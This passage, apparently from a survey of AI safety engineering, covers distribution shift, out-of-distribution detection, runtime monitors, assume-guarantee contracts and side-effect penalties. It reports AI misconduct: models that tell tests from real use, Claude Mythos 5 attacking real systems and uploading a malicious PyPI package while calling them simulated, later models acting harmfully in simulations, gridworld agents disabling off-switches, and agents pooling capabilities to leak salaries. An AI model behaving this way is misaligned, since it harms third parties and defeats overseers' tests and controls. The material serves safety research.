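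When the distribution shifts by a distance d, coverage can fall by as much as d, so a distance of 0.05 can lower it from 90% to 85%. Engineers can restore the 90% by weighting the old scores with w(x), but only under covariate shift and if the weights are correct.

An adaptive version makes no assumption about p\* at all. After each answer it updates the tolerated miss rate:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

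Here miss_t is 1 if the true label was missing from the set and 0 otherwise, so the sets grow after a miss. If α is 0.1 and γ is 0.01, the miss rate over 10,000 answers is within 0.91 percentage points of 10%, whatever the inputs were. The method requires someone to supply the true label after every answer. The guarantee also covers only the long run, so the robot could throw away many phones in its first week before the sets grew large enough.

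### When nobody can learn to detect the unfamiliar

If the robot can't be reliable with strange objects, it could at least recognise them and stop. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when it is possible to learn a detector from familiar data alone. In their setting, a fraction α of the inputs in use is unfamiliar, and the detector's risk is

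(1 − α) R_in + α R_out

where R_in is its error rate on familiar inputs and R_out is the rate at which it accepts unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable risk, in every situation under consideration, as the training data grow.

Training on familiar inputs alone cannot guarantee the best detector of unfamiliar inputs if the two kinds overlap. For example, a robot that knows doormats but not dogs may see a blurred brown shape that could be either a doormat or a sleeping dog. The best detector would accept the shape as familiar where dogs are rare and reject it where they are common. The training data contain no dogs, so they are the same in both places and produce the same detector, which must be wrong about the shape in one of them.

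Fang and colleagues proved that even when overlap is ruled out, detectors based on standard fully connected networks can learn detection across all the remaining situations only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but this is little help. An algorithm that accepted only the exact images it had seen in training would eventually approach zero risk, but only after it had seen nearly every image it would ever meet. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, a 2024 extension by Fang, Li and colleagues, gives similar impossibility results for AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. It concludes that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

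These results concern success in the worst case, and detectors often do reasonably well on benchmarks. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) identify which further assumptions make detection learnable. They also distinguish cases where engineers know in advance how much data they need from cases where the algorithm keeps collecting data until it has enough.

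| Assumption | Learnable at all? | With a sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| There is a gap wider than τ between them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and the probability density of one group varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| No overlap, and the familiar inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
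| The same, and the familiar inputs also have a probability density | Yes | No |

The result in the first row disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The simplest algorithm, in the second row, accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. If the gap exists, this detector never accepts an unfamiliar input.

It is hard to know whether a gap really separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Measured in pixels, a doormat photographed in bad light may be further from the training images than a dog of the right colour. Many practical detectors therefore measure distance inside a trained network, where similar objects tend to lie close together. Whether there is a gap then depends on how that network represents objects it has never seen, which has to be assumed. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2021 that detectors for large images could not even reliably recognise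 random noise as unusual.

They also warn that people start to ignore an alarm that goes off too often. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows something new, and a detector catches 95% of these images while raising a false alarm on 1% of the rest. For every 10,000 images, it will raise about 101 alarms, and about one of them will be real.

### Checking a proof's assumptions while the system runs

If engineers have proved that the robot is safe as long as assumption A holds, a monitor only has to check A, which can be easier than recognising every strange input. When A fails, the monitor hands control to a fallback, usually a simple controller with its own proof. The monitors described earlier for physical models work this way, and the same idea applies to a network's inputs.

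The assumption must be something a sensor can measure. The aircraft collision networks have five numerical inputs, so ten comparisons are enough to check whether all five lie in the range a proof covers. For an image network with proofs about small neighbourhoods, almost every new photograph would fail the check, and the robot would be in fallback mode almost all the time.

The fallback must also not depend on the assumption that failed. If the lights go out, a fallback that brakes and waits may be fine, but one that steers by the camera is useless. The proof must also allow for the delay before the fallback acts. If the monitor takes 0.3 seconds to detect the problem and switch controllers, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels another 0.3 metres before it starts to brake.

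In 2016 Amodei and colleagues knew of cautious fallback policies but of no work that combined them with the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Such a combination can check that a single input lies within the proved range, but one input isn't enough to show whether the distribution has changed. One image of carpet is unremarkable, and it takes many to establish that the robot now works in a carpeted building. The robot may soak a lot of carpet before the change is detected.

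### Goal misgeneralisation

In unfamiliar conditions, a system may become incompetent, or it may stay competent and pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the second failure. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level.

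When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still went skilfully to the right-hand end and usually ignored the coin. It had apparently learned "go right" instead of "get the coin". This differs from reward hacking because the written reward was correct. In training, the two goals had earned the same points, so the reward did not favour either one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity.

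Langosco and colleagues define a policy as having misgeneralised if it earns little reward in the new environment and its behaviour there is better explained as pursuing some goal than as an aimless mechanism. Such a failure is hard to detect because the levels with a moved coin look ordinary, and so does the agent's play. A monitor that checks for strange images or confused behaviour may detect neither. A statistical guarantee of 99% success on the training levels would still be true, but it would not cover the levels where the coin has moved.

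More varied training helps. The problem shrank greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. But the designer has to know what to vary. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line, and nothing in its training determined whether colour or shape mattered. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

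*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a remedy close to distributionally robust optimisation. The method trains the agent to minimise its largest regret across levels, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the policy earns there. This gives more weight to levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, if the designer's set of levels includes any. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies whether engineers could instead predict the learned goal from how they trained the agent. It examines agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

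In CoinRun, where the training environments were too narrow, trying to prove the property could have exposed the problem. The property is easy to write, and the game can produce a level with the coin in any position, so an environment model that allowed all positions would have yielded a counterexample at once. An office is harder to model in advance because engineers would need to list every feature of the training buildings that happened to coincide with the goal. Suppose the lost-property box stood beside the reception desk in every building where the robot trained. The robot may have learned to take phones to the box or to reception. If it learned to take them to reception, then in a building where the box is upstairs it might leave them on an unattended desk by the front door.

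### Models that can tell when they are being tested

Language models also generalise in ways their developers did not intend. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) connects goal misgeneralisation with "emergent misalignment", in which further training on a narrow set of data, such as bad advice, makes a model behave badly on many other subjects.

Distributional shift is harder to handle in safety tests of language models, because the model itself may be able to tell the tests (p0) from real use (p\*). In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5. Among the models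 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

These scores give a lower bound on the total variation distance. If the distance is d, no classifier can have an AUROC above 1 − (1 − d)²/2, so a score of 0.89 implies that d is at least 0.53. If a model misbehaves in 1% of such tests, the simple bound gives an upper limit of at least 54% on its rate of misbehaviour in real conversations. Part of this distance is harmless, because the test transcripts contain more short questions and the real ones contain more programming. But the bound can't separate that part from the rest.

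The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test act differently because of it. Li and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which strengthening or suppressing a model's internal signal for "this is a test" changed its safety-relevant behaviour. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

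*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a test remains representative when the task itself makes a model suspicious and users give it the same task, because the model will be suspicious in real use too. The problem is suspicion caused by signs that appear only in tests.

In 2026 several models mistook real systems for simulated ones, or said they did. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated.

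Follow-up experiments make it doubtful that Mythos 5 did harm only because it thought nothing was real, and its talk of simulation seems to have been at least partly an excuse. When Anthropic replayed the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model admitted more risk of harm but carried on much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that the same model had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated that test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

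Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took a severely harmful action in about 30% of Anthropic's simulated replications, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. They did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so the result does not establish what they would do on a real network. Anthropic says that building tests representative of a model's behaviour in use is an open research problem.

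Tests would become informative again if engineers could prove that a model acts the same way on any two inputs that differ only in signs of a test. To do so, they would have to specify those signs, and nobody has a list of them. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models still put the chance of a test at between 15% and 55% when the prompt told them they were talking to real users, apparently because of the wording of the conversation. Verifiers are also far from handling networks of this size. Even a successful proof would not show that the model is safe, because a model that attacked real and simulated servers alike would satisfy the property.

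## Combining proofs about parts into a proof about the whole

The cleaning robot consists of a camera, a neural network that interprets its images, a controller that chooses its movements, and motors and brakes. Engineers can prove useful properties of several of these parts separately, but a proof that the robot never drives into anyone has to cover all of them together. If four parts have 1,000 states each, four separate proofs have only 4,000 states to cover, while the whole robot can have up to a trillion combinations. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines with learned components, describes a faithful model of such a complete system as generally intractable to build and verify.

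Separate proofs also save work later. If engineers retrain the network, they have to check it again, but the proof about the brakes still holds.

### The assume-guarantee rule

The basic rule for combining proofs is short:

- If M1 guarantees A,
- and M2 guarantees P whenever A holds,
- then M1 and M2 together guarantee P.

Let M1 be the camera and its network, and let A be the guarantee that every distance estimate is within 0.5 m of the true distance. Let M2 be the controller with the motors and brakes, and let P be the guarantee that the robot never drives closer than 1 m to a person. The controller always stops the robot while the estimated distance is still at least 1.5 m. If A holds, the true distance is at least 1 m, so P holds too. Neither the proof about the controller nor the guarantee A refers to details inside the other part, such as pixels or brakes. Each part's assumption and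 guarantee form a contract.

The terms in a contract must have the same meaning for both parts. Suppose the network estimates the distance from the camera lens, the controller treats it as the distance from the front bumper, and the lens sits 0.4 m behind the bumper. Each part satisfies the contract as its engineers understood it, but the bumper can still come within 0.6 m of somebody. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* therefore treats the interfaces between parts as something to verify in their own right.

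The rule needs more care when each part relies on the other. Suppose two robots share a corridor, and each is proved to keep left as long as the other does. Both could still swerve at the same moment, because each proof applies only while the other robot keeps left. Engineers can fix this by proving that both robots start on the left, and that each keeps left at the next step if the other has kept left so far. Neither can then be the first to swerve, so neither ever does. This step-by-step argument works for safety properties, but not for proving that something will eventually happen. For example, if each robot is proved only to move aside once the other has moved, both can wait forever.

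*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) defines the joint contract of two parts that satisfy some of each other's assumptions. The joint guarantee is that both guarantees hold. The joint assumption allows a run if the run satisfies both assumptions, or if the two guarantees together rule it out. The environment therefore only has to satisfy the assumptions that the parts don't satisfy for each other.

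### A promise that holds 99.9% of the time

No camera network keeps its estimates within 0.5 m on every image. If a network does so on 99.9% of images and the robot processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, about 36 estimates an hour will be off by more than 0.5 m. The premise "M1 guarantees A" is then false, so the rule can't be used to prove P.

The danger from the 36 errors depends on when they occur. If they are isolated, the controller can take the median of the last three estimates, which is reliable as long as at most one of the three is wrong. If the errors were independent, two would fall within the same three images only about once every 14 hours. But images taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so an object that causes one error will probably cause another. All 36 errors could occur in a row over 3.6 seconds, and the median would not help.

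Probabilistic contracts replace "always" with a stated probability. *ScenicProver*, the tool that needs only a simulator of the environment, combines them with the union bound. If one contract holds in at least a share p1 of all runs and another in at least a share p2, both hold in at least

p1 + p2 − 1

of them. With 99% for the camera and 98% for the brakes, the robot as a whole is safe in at least 97% of runs. This is true even if the camera and the brakes tend to fail together. The tool assumes independence only between the pieces of evidence, so that it can multiply their confidence levels. Two figures that each have 99.9% confidence give a combined figure with 99.8%.

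These contracts describe whole runs, so a success rate per image is not enough. For an hour of 36,000 images with an error rate of 0.1%, the union bound gives a negative lower bound on the probability of no errors, which guarantees nothing. To certify that 99% of hours pass without a bad estimate, the same method needs an error rate of at most one in 3.6 million images. Establishing that rate by testing would take about 11 million independent images without an error.

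*ScenicProver* does better when engineers know the conditions in which a part is reliable. One of its case studies simulates a car that brakes automatically for the car ahead. The car uses the median reading of three distance sensors: a radar that is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, a laser that is accurate in clear air, and a camera with no guarantee. When the radar and the laser are both accurate, so is the median, whatever the camera reports. This proof covers 35% of the simulated situations, so the researchers could spend all their testing time on the other 65%. After eight hours of simulation, they could guarantee safety in 94.59% of runs, compared with 91.55% without the sensor guarantees. In a second case study, about a drone flying along a wall in the wind, the figures were 99.81% and 99.61%.

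A car that was safe in only 94.59% of runs would be unacceptable, but this figure is a lower bound, so the true rate may be higher. The bound also depends on things the researchers did not check. They assumed that the sensor guarantees hold and that full braking works at least 99% of the time, and they left the difference between the simulator and a real road for future work.

### Agents that fail together

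Independence is a much riskier assumption when the parts are AI agents. Companies often have one agent check another's work. If the writer and the reviewer each fail on 10% of tasks, multiplying those rates gives a 1% chance that both fail on the same task, but this is correct only if their failures are independent.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested this assumption in 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were instances of the same model, Mistral Small 24B, both failed on 90.0% of the missions where at least one failed. If each agent failed on 10% of tasks, that overlap would mean that both fail on about 9.5%, so the reviewer would add almost nothing. Using a different model for one of the agents significantly weakened the association between their failures. Choosing that model from a different company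 made no further measurable difference.

The union bound stays valid here but may be useless. For four agents that each succeed 75% of the time, it guarantees a joint success rate of only 4 × 0.75 − 3 = 0. Bhardwaj and colleagues improve on this by measuring how often the agents succeed in various combinations and then calculating the worst joint success rate that fits the measurements. In a four-stage pipeline, ten such measurements guaranteed a success rate of at least 24.6%, and 14 guaranteed at least 41.2%. They advise against fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence between agents because, if the model is wrong, more data only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

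Contracts between agents are still at an early stage. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a system called ContrAgent, which turns rules about an agent's tool calls into automata and enforces them while the agent works, much as a shield does. Its verdicts are deterministic, and it checks each call far faster than a second AI model could. The paper leaves combining contracts across several agents to future work.

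### TaxiNet: working out what the network must promise

The assumption A must be strong enough for the proof about the controller to succeed and weak enough for a real network to satisfy. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes finding suitable assumptions as the main challenge for this kind of reasoning.

The most thoroughly studied example is an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along airport taxiways. A camera photographs the taxiway, and a 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

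Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, considered it infeasible to prove anything of this kind about the camera and the network. They reversed the usual order and calculated what the network would have to promise:

1. They divided positions and angles into a few ranges each, and modelled the controller and the movement of the aircraft as a finite set of states.
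2. They checked that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct. This isolates mistakes in the controller from mistakes in the network.
3. They then allowed the network to report anything at all, and worked backwards from the unsafe states to find every sequence of estimates that could lead there.
4. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption. Any network that keeps to them is safe in this system, and any network that doesn't can cause a violation.

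The result still holds for many wrong estimates. Suppose the aircraft is well to the right of the line and pointing further right. The network may wrongly estimate that the aircraft is on the line but pointing right, or that it is to the right of the line but pointing straight ahead. Either estimate still makes the controller turn left, which is the correct response. Boeing's engineers used these conditions to help decide what to require of the network.

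The assumption was also smaller than the model of the controller and aircraft. With three ranges for the position, the assumption had seven states and the model had 99. With 101 ranges, the assumption had 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute, while the model had 92,709 states.

Since nobody could prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, Păsăreanu and colleagues turned the assumption into a monitor that stops the system when the network's estimates depart from a safe sequence. A real aircraft has no access to its true position, so the monitor can check only the estimates, which makes it stricter. In their model, the monitored aircraft never broke either safety rule. However, the chance that the monitor would intervene approached 100% as the journey grew longer, rising more slowly with a more accurate network. Stopping is probably safe on an empty taxiway but may not be on one that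 crosses a runway.

### TaxiNet with probabilities

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, asked instead how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway with the network it actually has. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted its mistakes. For example, when the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network recognised this 67.5% of the time. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of these probabilities, which a model checker can combine with the controller. The table's size does not depend on the size of the network.

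The system also has a check that looks for patterns in the network's internal activity associated with errors. About 82% of the images passed, and on those the network's accuracy in judging the angle rose from 70% to 76%. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row.

The analysis assumes that conditions stay the same as in the test images and that those images are independent, representative samples. The model also treats each new photograph as an independent sample. With a failure rate of 17.9% per image, the probability of ten failures in a row would then be about three in 100 million. But a low sun shining into the lens could cause ten failures within a second.

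In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) relaxed the assumption of constant conditions. They found that TaxiNet judged the angle correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They made a separate table for each lighting condition and calculated the risk over two successive periods of 20 steps. In each case, the aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre line and pointing straight ahead.

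| Light in the two periods | Highest probability of breaking a safety rule |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table overstates the system's danger in good light by a factor of ten and doesn't show how badly it performs in the dark.

To join periods together, Watson and colleagues use a version of the assume-guarantee rule. They look for a condition on the aircraft's likely position that every period preserves, provided the aircraft hasn't already failed. If the aircraft fails with probability at most ε in each period that starts in this condition, then it fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k over k periods in any order. For TaxiNet they proved this with ε = 0.306, which gives an upper bound of 84% over five periods. The proof holds for any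 sequence of light and dark, but the bound is too high to justify operating an aircraft. Watson and colleagues recommend treating the high figures with caution because their models are coarse.

### Two safe agents, one unsafe pair

A different problem arises when engineers check each part alone and make no assumptions about the others. Suppose one office agent can read the payroll but can't contact anyone outside the company, and another can send e-mail to anyone but can't read the payroll. Neither can leak salaries on its own, but if they can exchange messages, the first can send the salaries to the second, which can e-mail them outside the company.

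Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, expresses this as a theorem about capabilities. Let u1 and u2 be two capabilities and f a forbidden one, with the single rule

u1 and u2 together make f available

An agent with only u1 can't reach f, nor can an agent with only u2, but a team of agents with both can. Sets of capabilities that are safe separately may therefore be unsafe when combined. This is the smallest possible example, and the problem doesn't arise if every rule has only one precondition.

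Spera acknowledges that this is "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians and computer scientists knew of equivalent results, and security engineers have dealt for decades with attackers who combine harmless permissions in harmful ways. The paper's contribution is to apply the idea to AI agents and work out how hard it is to check a team of them. Given a complete list of rules, the time a computer needs to find everything a team can reach is proportional to the size of the list, but finding all the minimal dangerous combinations in advance is much harder.

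To see how common such rules are, Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools, taken from two public collections. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed two or more earlier capabilities jointly. The share was 47.4% in one collection and 36.5% in the other. These figures count joint dependencies of any kind, such as needing both a flight and a hotel before issuing an itinerary, and do not measure how often agents reach something forbidden. For one collection, a program identified the dependencies, and people checked only a tenth of its results. Tests on two further collections were still pending. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, and the method is the subject of a provisional patent application.

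The theorem is consistent with the assume-guarantee rule. A proof that salaries never leak would have to assume that whoever receives the payroll agent's messages can't pass them on. The e-mail agent can, so the rule could not be used to prove the pair safe. Spera concludes too broadly that architectures which validate parts individually have no formal guarantee for the whole, which is true only if the checks ignore what the other parts can do. In practice, though, nobody could write such an assumption about a language model with access to e-mail, a web browser and a programming environment, because there is no complete list of what it can do.

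### Secrets

A system can reveal a secret even when none of its parts reveals it alone. Suppose the robot must not reveal whether the office is empty at night, and two of its programs share a random bit r. One program publishes a status code that equals r if the office is occupied and the opposite of r if it is empty. The other program, which has no access to whether the office is empty, publishes r in a diagnostic log. Each published bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not the office is empty, so neither reveals anything alone. But a burglar who compares the two bits learns that the office is empty if they differ and occupied if they match.

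The basic rule doesn't prevent this because it concerns properties of single runs, such as whether a mop touched an outlet. Secrecy requires that an observer see the same pattern of outputs whether the office is empty or not, so checking it means comparing runs. Computer scientists call such requirements information-flow properties.

Secrecy properties can also fail when engineers fill in the details of a design. Suppose a specification lets a program publish either 0 or 1 at any time, which reveals nothing about a secret bit s. A program that always publishes s meets this specification but reveals the secret. Some stricter secrecy properties still hold when systems are combined, but they also reject some systems that leak nothing.

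### Accidents in which no part fails

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) raises the broader objection that safety belongs to a whole system, including the people and organisations that build and run it. It draws on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who emphasises that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. The paper argues that good results for a component are necessary but don't establish safety. Citing Dobbe, it adds that many AI safety techniques mainly improve how a product functions and push responsibility for safety onto front-line developers and users.

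The cleaning robot could cause an accident of this kind. Suppose engineers have proved that it stops whenever anyone is within a metre. During a fire alarm, people crowd towards an exit where the robot is working. It stops, as the engineers proved it would, and blocks the doorway.

Someone who designs systems with contracts could reply that the specification was incomplete. The engineers should start from a property of the whole building, such as "the robot never blocks an exit during an alarm", and work out what each part must promise. They would find that the controller has to know about the alarm, and that nobody had connected the two. Contracts therefore help with the interactions that worry Kroll and colleagues, because they force engineers to write down what each part expects from the others. Contracts are also hard to do without when nobody can verify the complete system in one piece.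 But the engineers still have to think of the requirement about exits themselves.

One of Kroll and colleagues' cases gives reasons both for and against relying on explicit contracts. When Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX 8, it argued to regulators that the subsystem had already worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and Boeing didn't tell the pilots. Fatal crashes followed, and the aircraft was grounded for more than a year. An explicit contract would have listed what the subsystem assumed about the aircraft and its pilots, and might have shown that the evidence from the tanker didn't apply to the airliner. But Kroll and colleagues attribute the failure to business pressure that led Boeing to suppress many safety activities, so Boeing could have skipped the contract too.

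People are also difficult to include as parts, because a contract can only assume that they respond in time, and the operator of the Uber test car did not. Kroll and colleagues make a related criticism that organisations often accept a manufacturer's low failure rate for a component and multiply it with others, although the rate only holds for equipment in good repair. The union bound does not require failures to be independent, but it still needs correct rates. An owner who is short of money may put off servicing the robot's brakes and cleaning its camera in the same month, which would make both rates wrong.

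## Side effects: limiting what an agent may change

An objective covers only what its designer thought to include. The cleaning robot breaks the vase because its reward leaves vases out. The designer never decided that vases were worthless, but the omission has the same effect. If the robot earns 1 point for a mopped floor and loses 0.01 for every second it takes, it scores 0.01 more by knocking the vase over to save a second.

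Amodei and colleagues expect unplanned changes to be harmful on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. The designer of a cleaning robot wants it to mop the floor and leave everything else alone, but "everything else" is hard to express as a formula.

### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met this difficulty in 1969 when they tried to describe actions in formal logic. A formula stating that mopping makes the floor wet does not imply that the walls keep their colour. They needed another formula for every fact that each action leaves unchanged, so 50 actions and 1,000 facts could require almost 50,000 formulas. They called this the frame problem. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) describes avoiding side effects as a version of the frame problem, because each action can have many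 effects and nobody can penalise all the bad ones separately.

Planning programs usually get around the frame problem by assuming that anything an action's description omits stays the same. The default for an objective is much less helpful, because the agent incurs no penalty for changing anything the objective omits. Researchers have tried to correct this either by penalizing the agent for change in general or by preventing it from changing anything it lacks permission to change.

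### Charging for change

The simplest penalty for side effects is the distance between the present state and the starting state. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot with this penalty would resist all change, including changes that people make. If someone picked up a coffee cup, the robot would try to put it back. The penalty also depends on how engineers describe the state, since a spinning fan can be described as constant or as constantly changing.

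*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures lost options instead. Let C(s, x) be γ^n if the robot needs n steps to get from state s to state x, and 0 if it can't get there, where γ is slightly below 1. The penalty for being in state s instead of a baseline state b is

(1/|S|) · Σ_x max(0, C(b, x) − C(s, x))

where the sum covers all |S| states. Breaking the vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so it costs a lot. Moving a chair costs little because the robot can move it back. The exact calculation needs the distance between every pair of states, however, and an office with 10^20 arrangements has 10^40 pairs.

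*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) replaces the list of states with a few auxiliary goals, which can be random. The agent pays for any change in how well it could pursue them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which takes up the idea again, gives the reward in this form:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

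R is the ordinary reward and ∅ means doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect for auxiliary goal i after action a. One choice for Scale(s) is the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), if all the auxiliary rewards are positive. The designer chooses λ, the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are putting the vase on a shelf and reaching the kitchen, and the robot is choosing its next move:

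| Action | Value for the shelf goal | Value for the kitchen goal | Penalty / Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Drive around the vase | 8 | 6 | 1/13 ≈ 0.08 |
| Knock the vase over | 0 | 6 | 9/13 ≈ 0.69 |

If knocking the vase over earns 0.2 more ordinary reward than driving around it, the robot avoids the vase only if λ · 8/13 > 0.2, or λ > 0.325. If the penalty is very strong, the robot may not mop at all.

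The formula also penalises the robot for getting closer to the kitchen, because it counts gains as well as losses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* explains that this helps to remove incentives to manipulate or preserve particular abilities. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising influence with a similar aim, so that a robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it did not plan to use the water. To show how hard influence is to measure, they gave the example of an agent that can either press a button that cuts the power to a million homes or leave it alone. By the standard information-theoretic measure, this agent has only one bit of control.

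### Compared with what?

Each of these penalties needs a baseline, and a poor one can create side effects of its own. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* tests several baselines in five small gridworlds. In each, the agent has to complete a task without one particular side effect:

- pushing a crate into a corner, where it stays stuck
- bumping into a person
- disabling an off-switch
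- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person

| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Attainable utility, baseline: the starting state | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
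| Attainable utility, baseline: never having acted | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Attainable utility, baseline: doing nothing now, losses only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Attainable utility, baseline: doing nothing now | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

If the baseline is the starting state, the moving pallet counts as a change, so the agent stops it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase breaks in that world, so an agent that rescues it keeps being penalized while the vase is intact. The agent therefore collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Penalties that count only lost options don't deter the agent from interfering with its off-switch, because avoiding shutdown removes none of its options.

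Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment solves all five problems, but doing nothing isn't always harmless. A robot holding a heavy box, for example, would drop it by doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, which also uses this baseline, warns that an agent isn't penalized for damage that inaction would have caused anyway. If a car would run off the road at a bend unless it steered, the baseline includes running off the road. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a baseline is hard to define without referring to the task.

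The proofs about these penalties concern how they are calculated and set no upper limit on the damage an agent can do. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, proves that the penalty converges with probability 1 as the agent learns. It also proves that, with a suitable scale, the penalty stays the same when the auxiliary rewards are multiplied by a positive constant or have a constant added to them.

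The evidence that the penalty prevents side effects comes from experiments. Turner and colleagues found that a single random auxiliary reward was enough for an agent to complete its tasks and avoid many side effects in much larger environments, which they call rather surprising. This does not guarantee that the agent will avoid every side effect, so a designer who needs the vase to survive in every case still has to state that as a property and verify it.

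### The frame rule

Computer scientists have a better answer to the frame problem for programs. Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, lets a proof about a small piece of memory extend automatically to the rest. In the following two lines, the braces give the state of memory before and after a command that stores 2 in cell x:

{x ↦ 1} [x] := 2 {x ↦ 2}

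{x ↦ 1 ∗ y ↦ 7} [x] := 2 {x ↦ 2 ∗ y ↦ 7}

The symbol ↦ means "contains", and ∗ means that the two statements concern separate parts of memory. The second line follows from the first by the frame rule, so it needs no separate proof. Under this rule, if command C turns P into Q, it also turns P ∗ R into Q ∗ R. R can be any statement about the rest of memory, even one that describes a billion other cells, provided that C doesn't assign a new value to a variable that appears in R.

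The rule is sound because the first line implies that the command touches no existing memory except cell x. A command that also wrote to y would have no valid proof from {x ↦ 1} alone. Engineers therefore only need to list what a program may touch, which is usually a short list, and the rule guarantees that everything else is unchanged.

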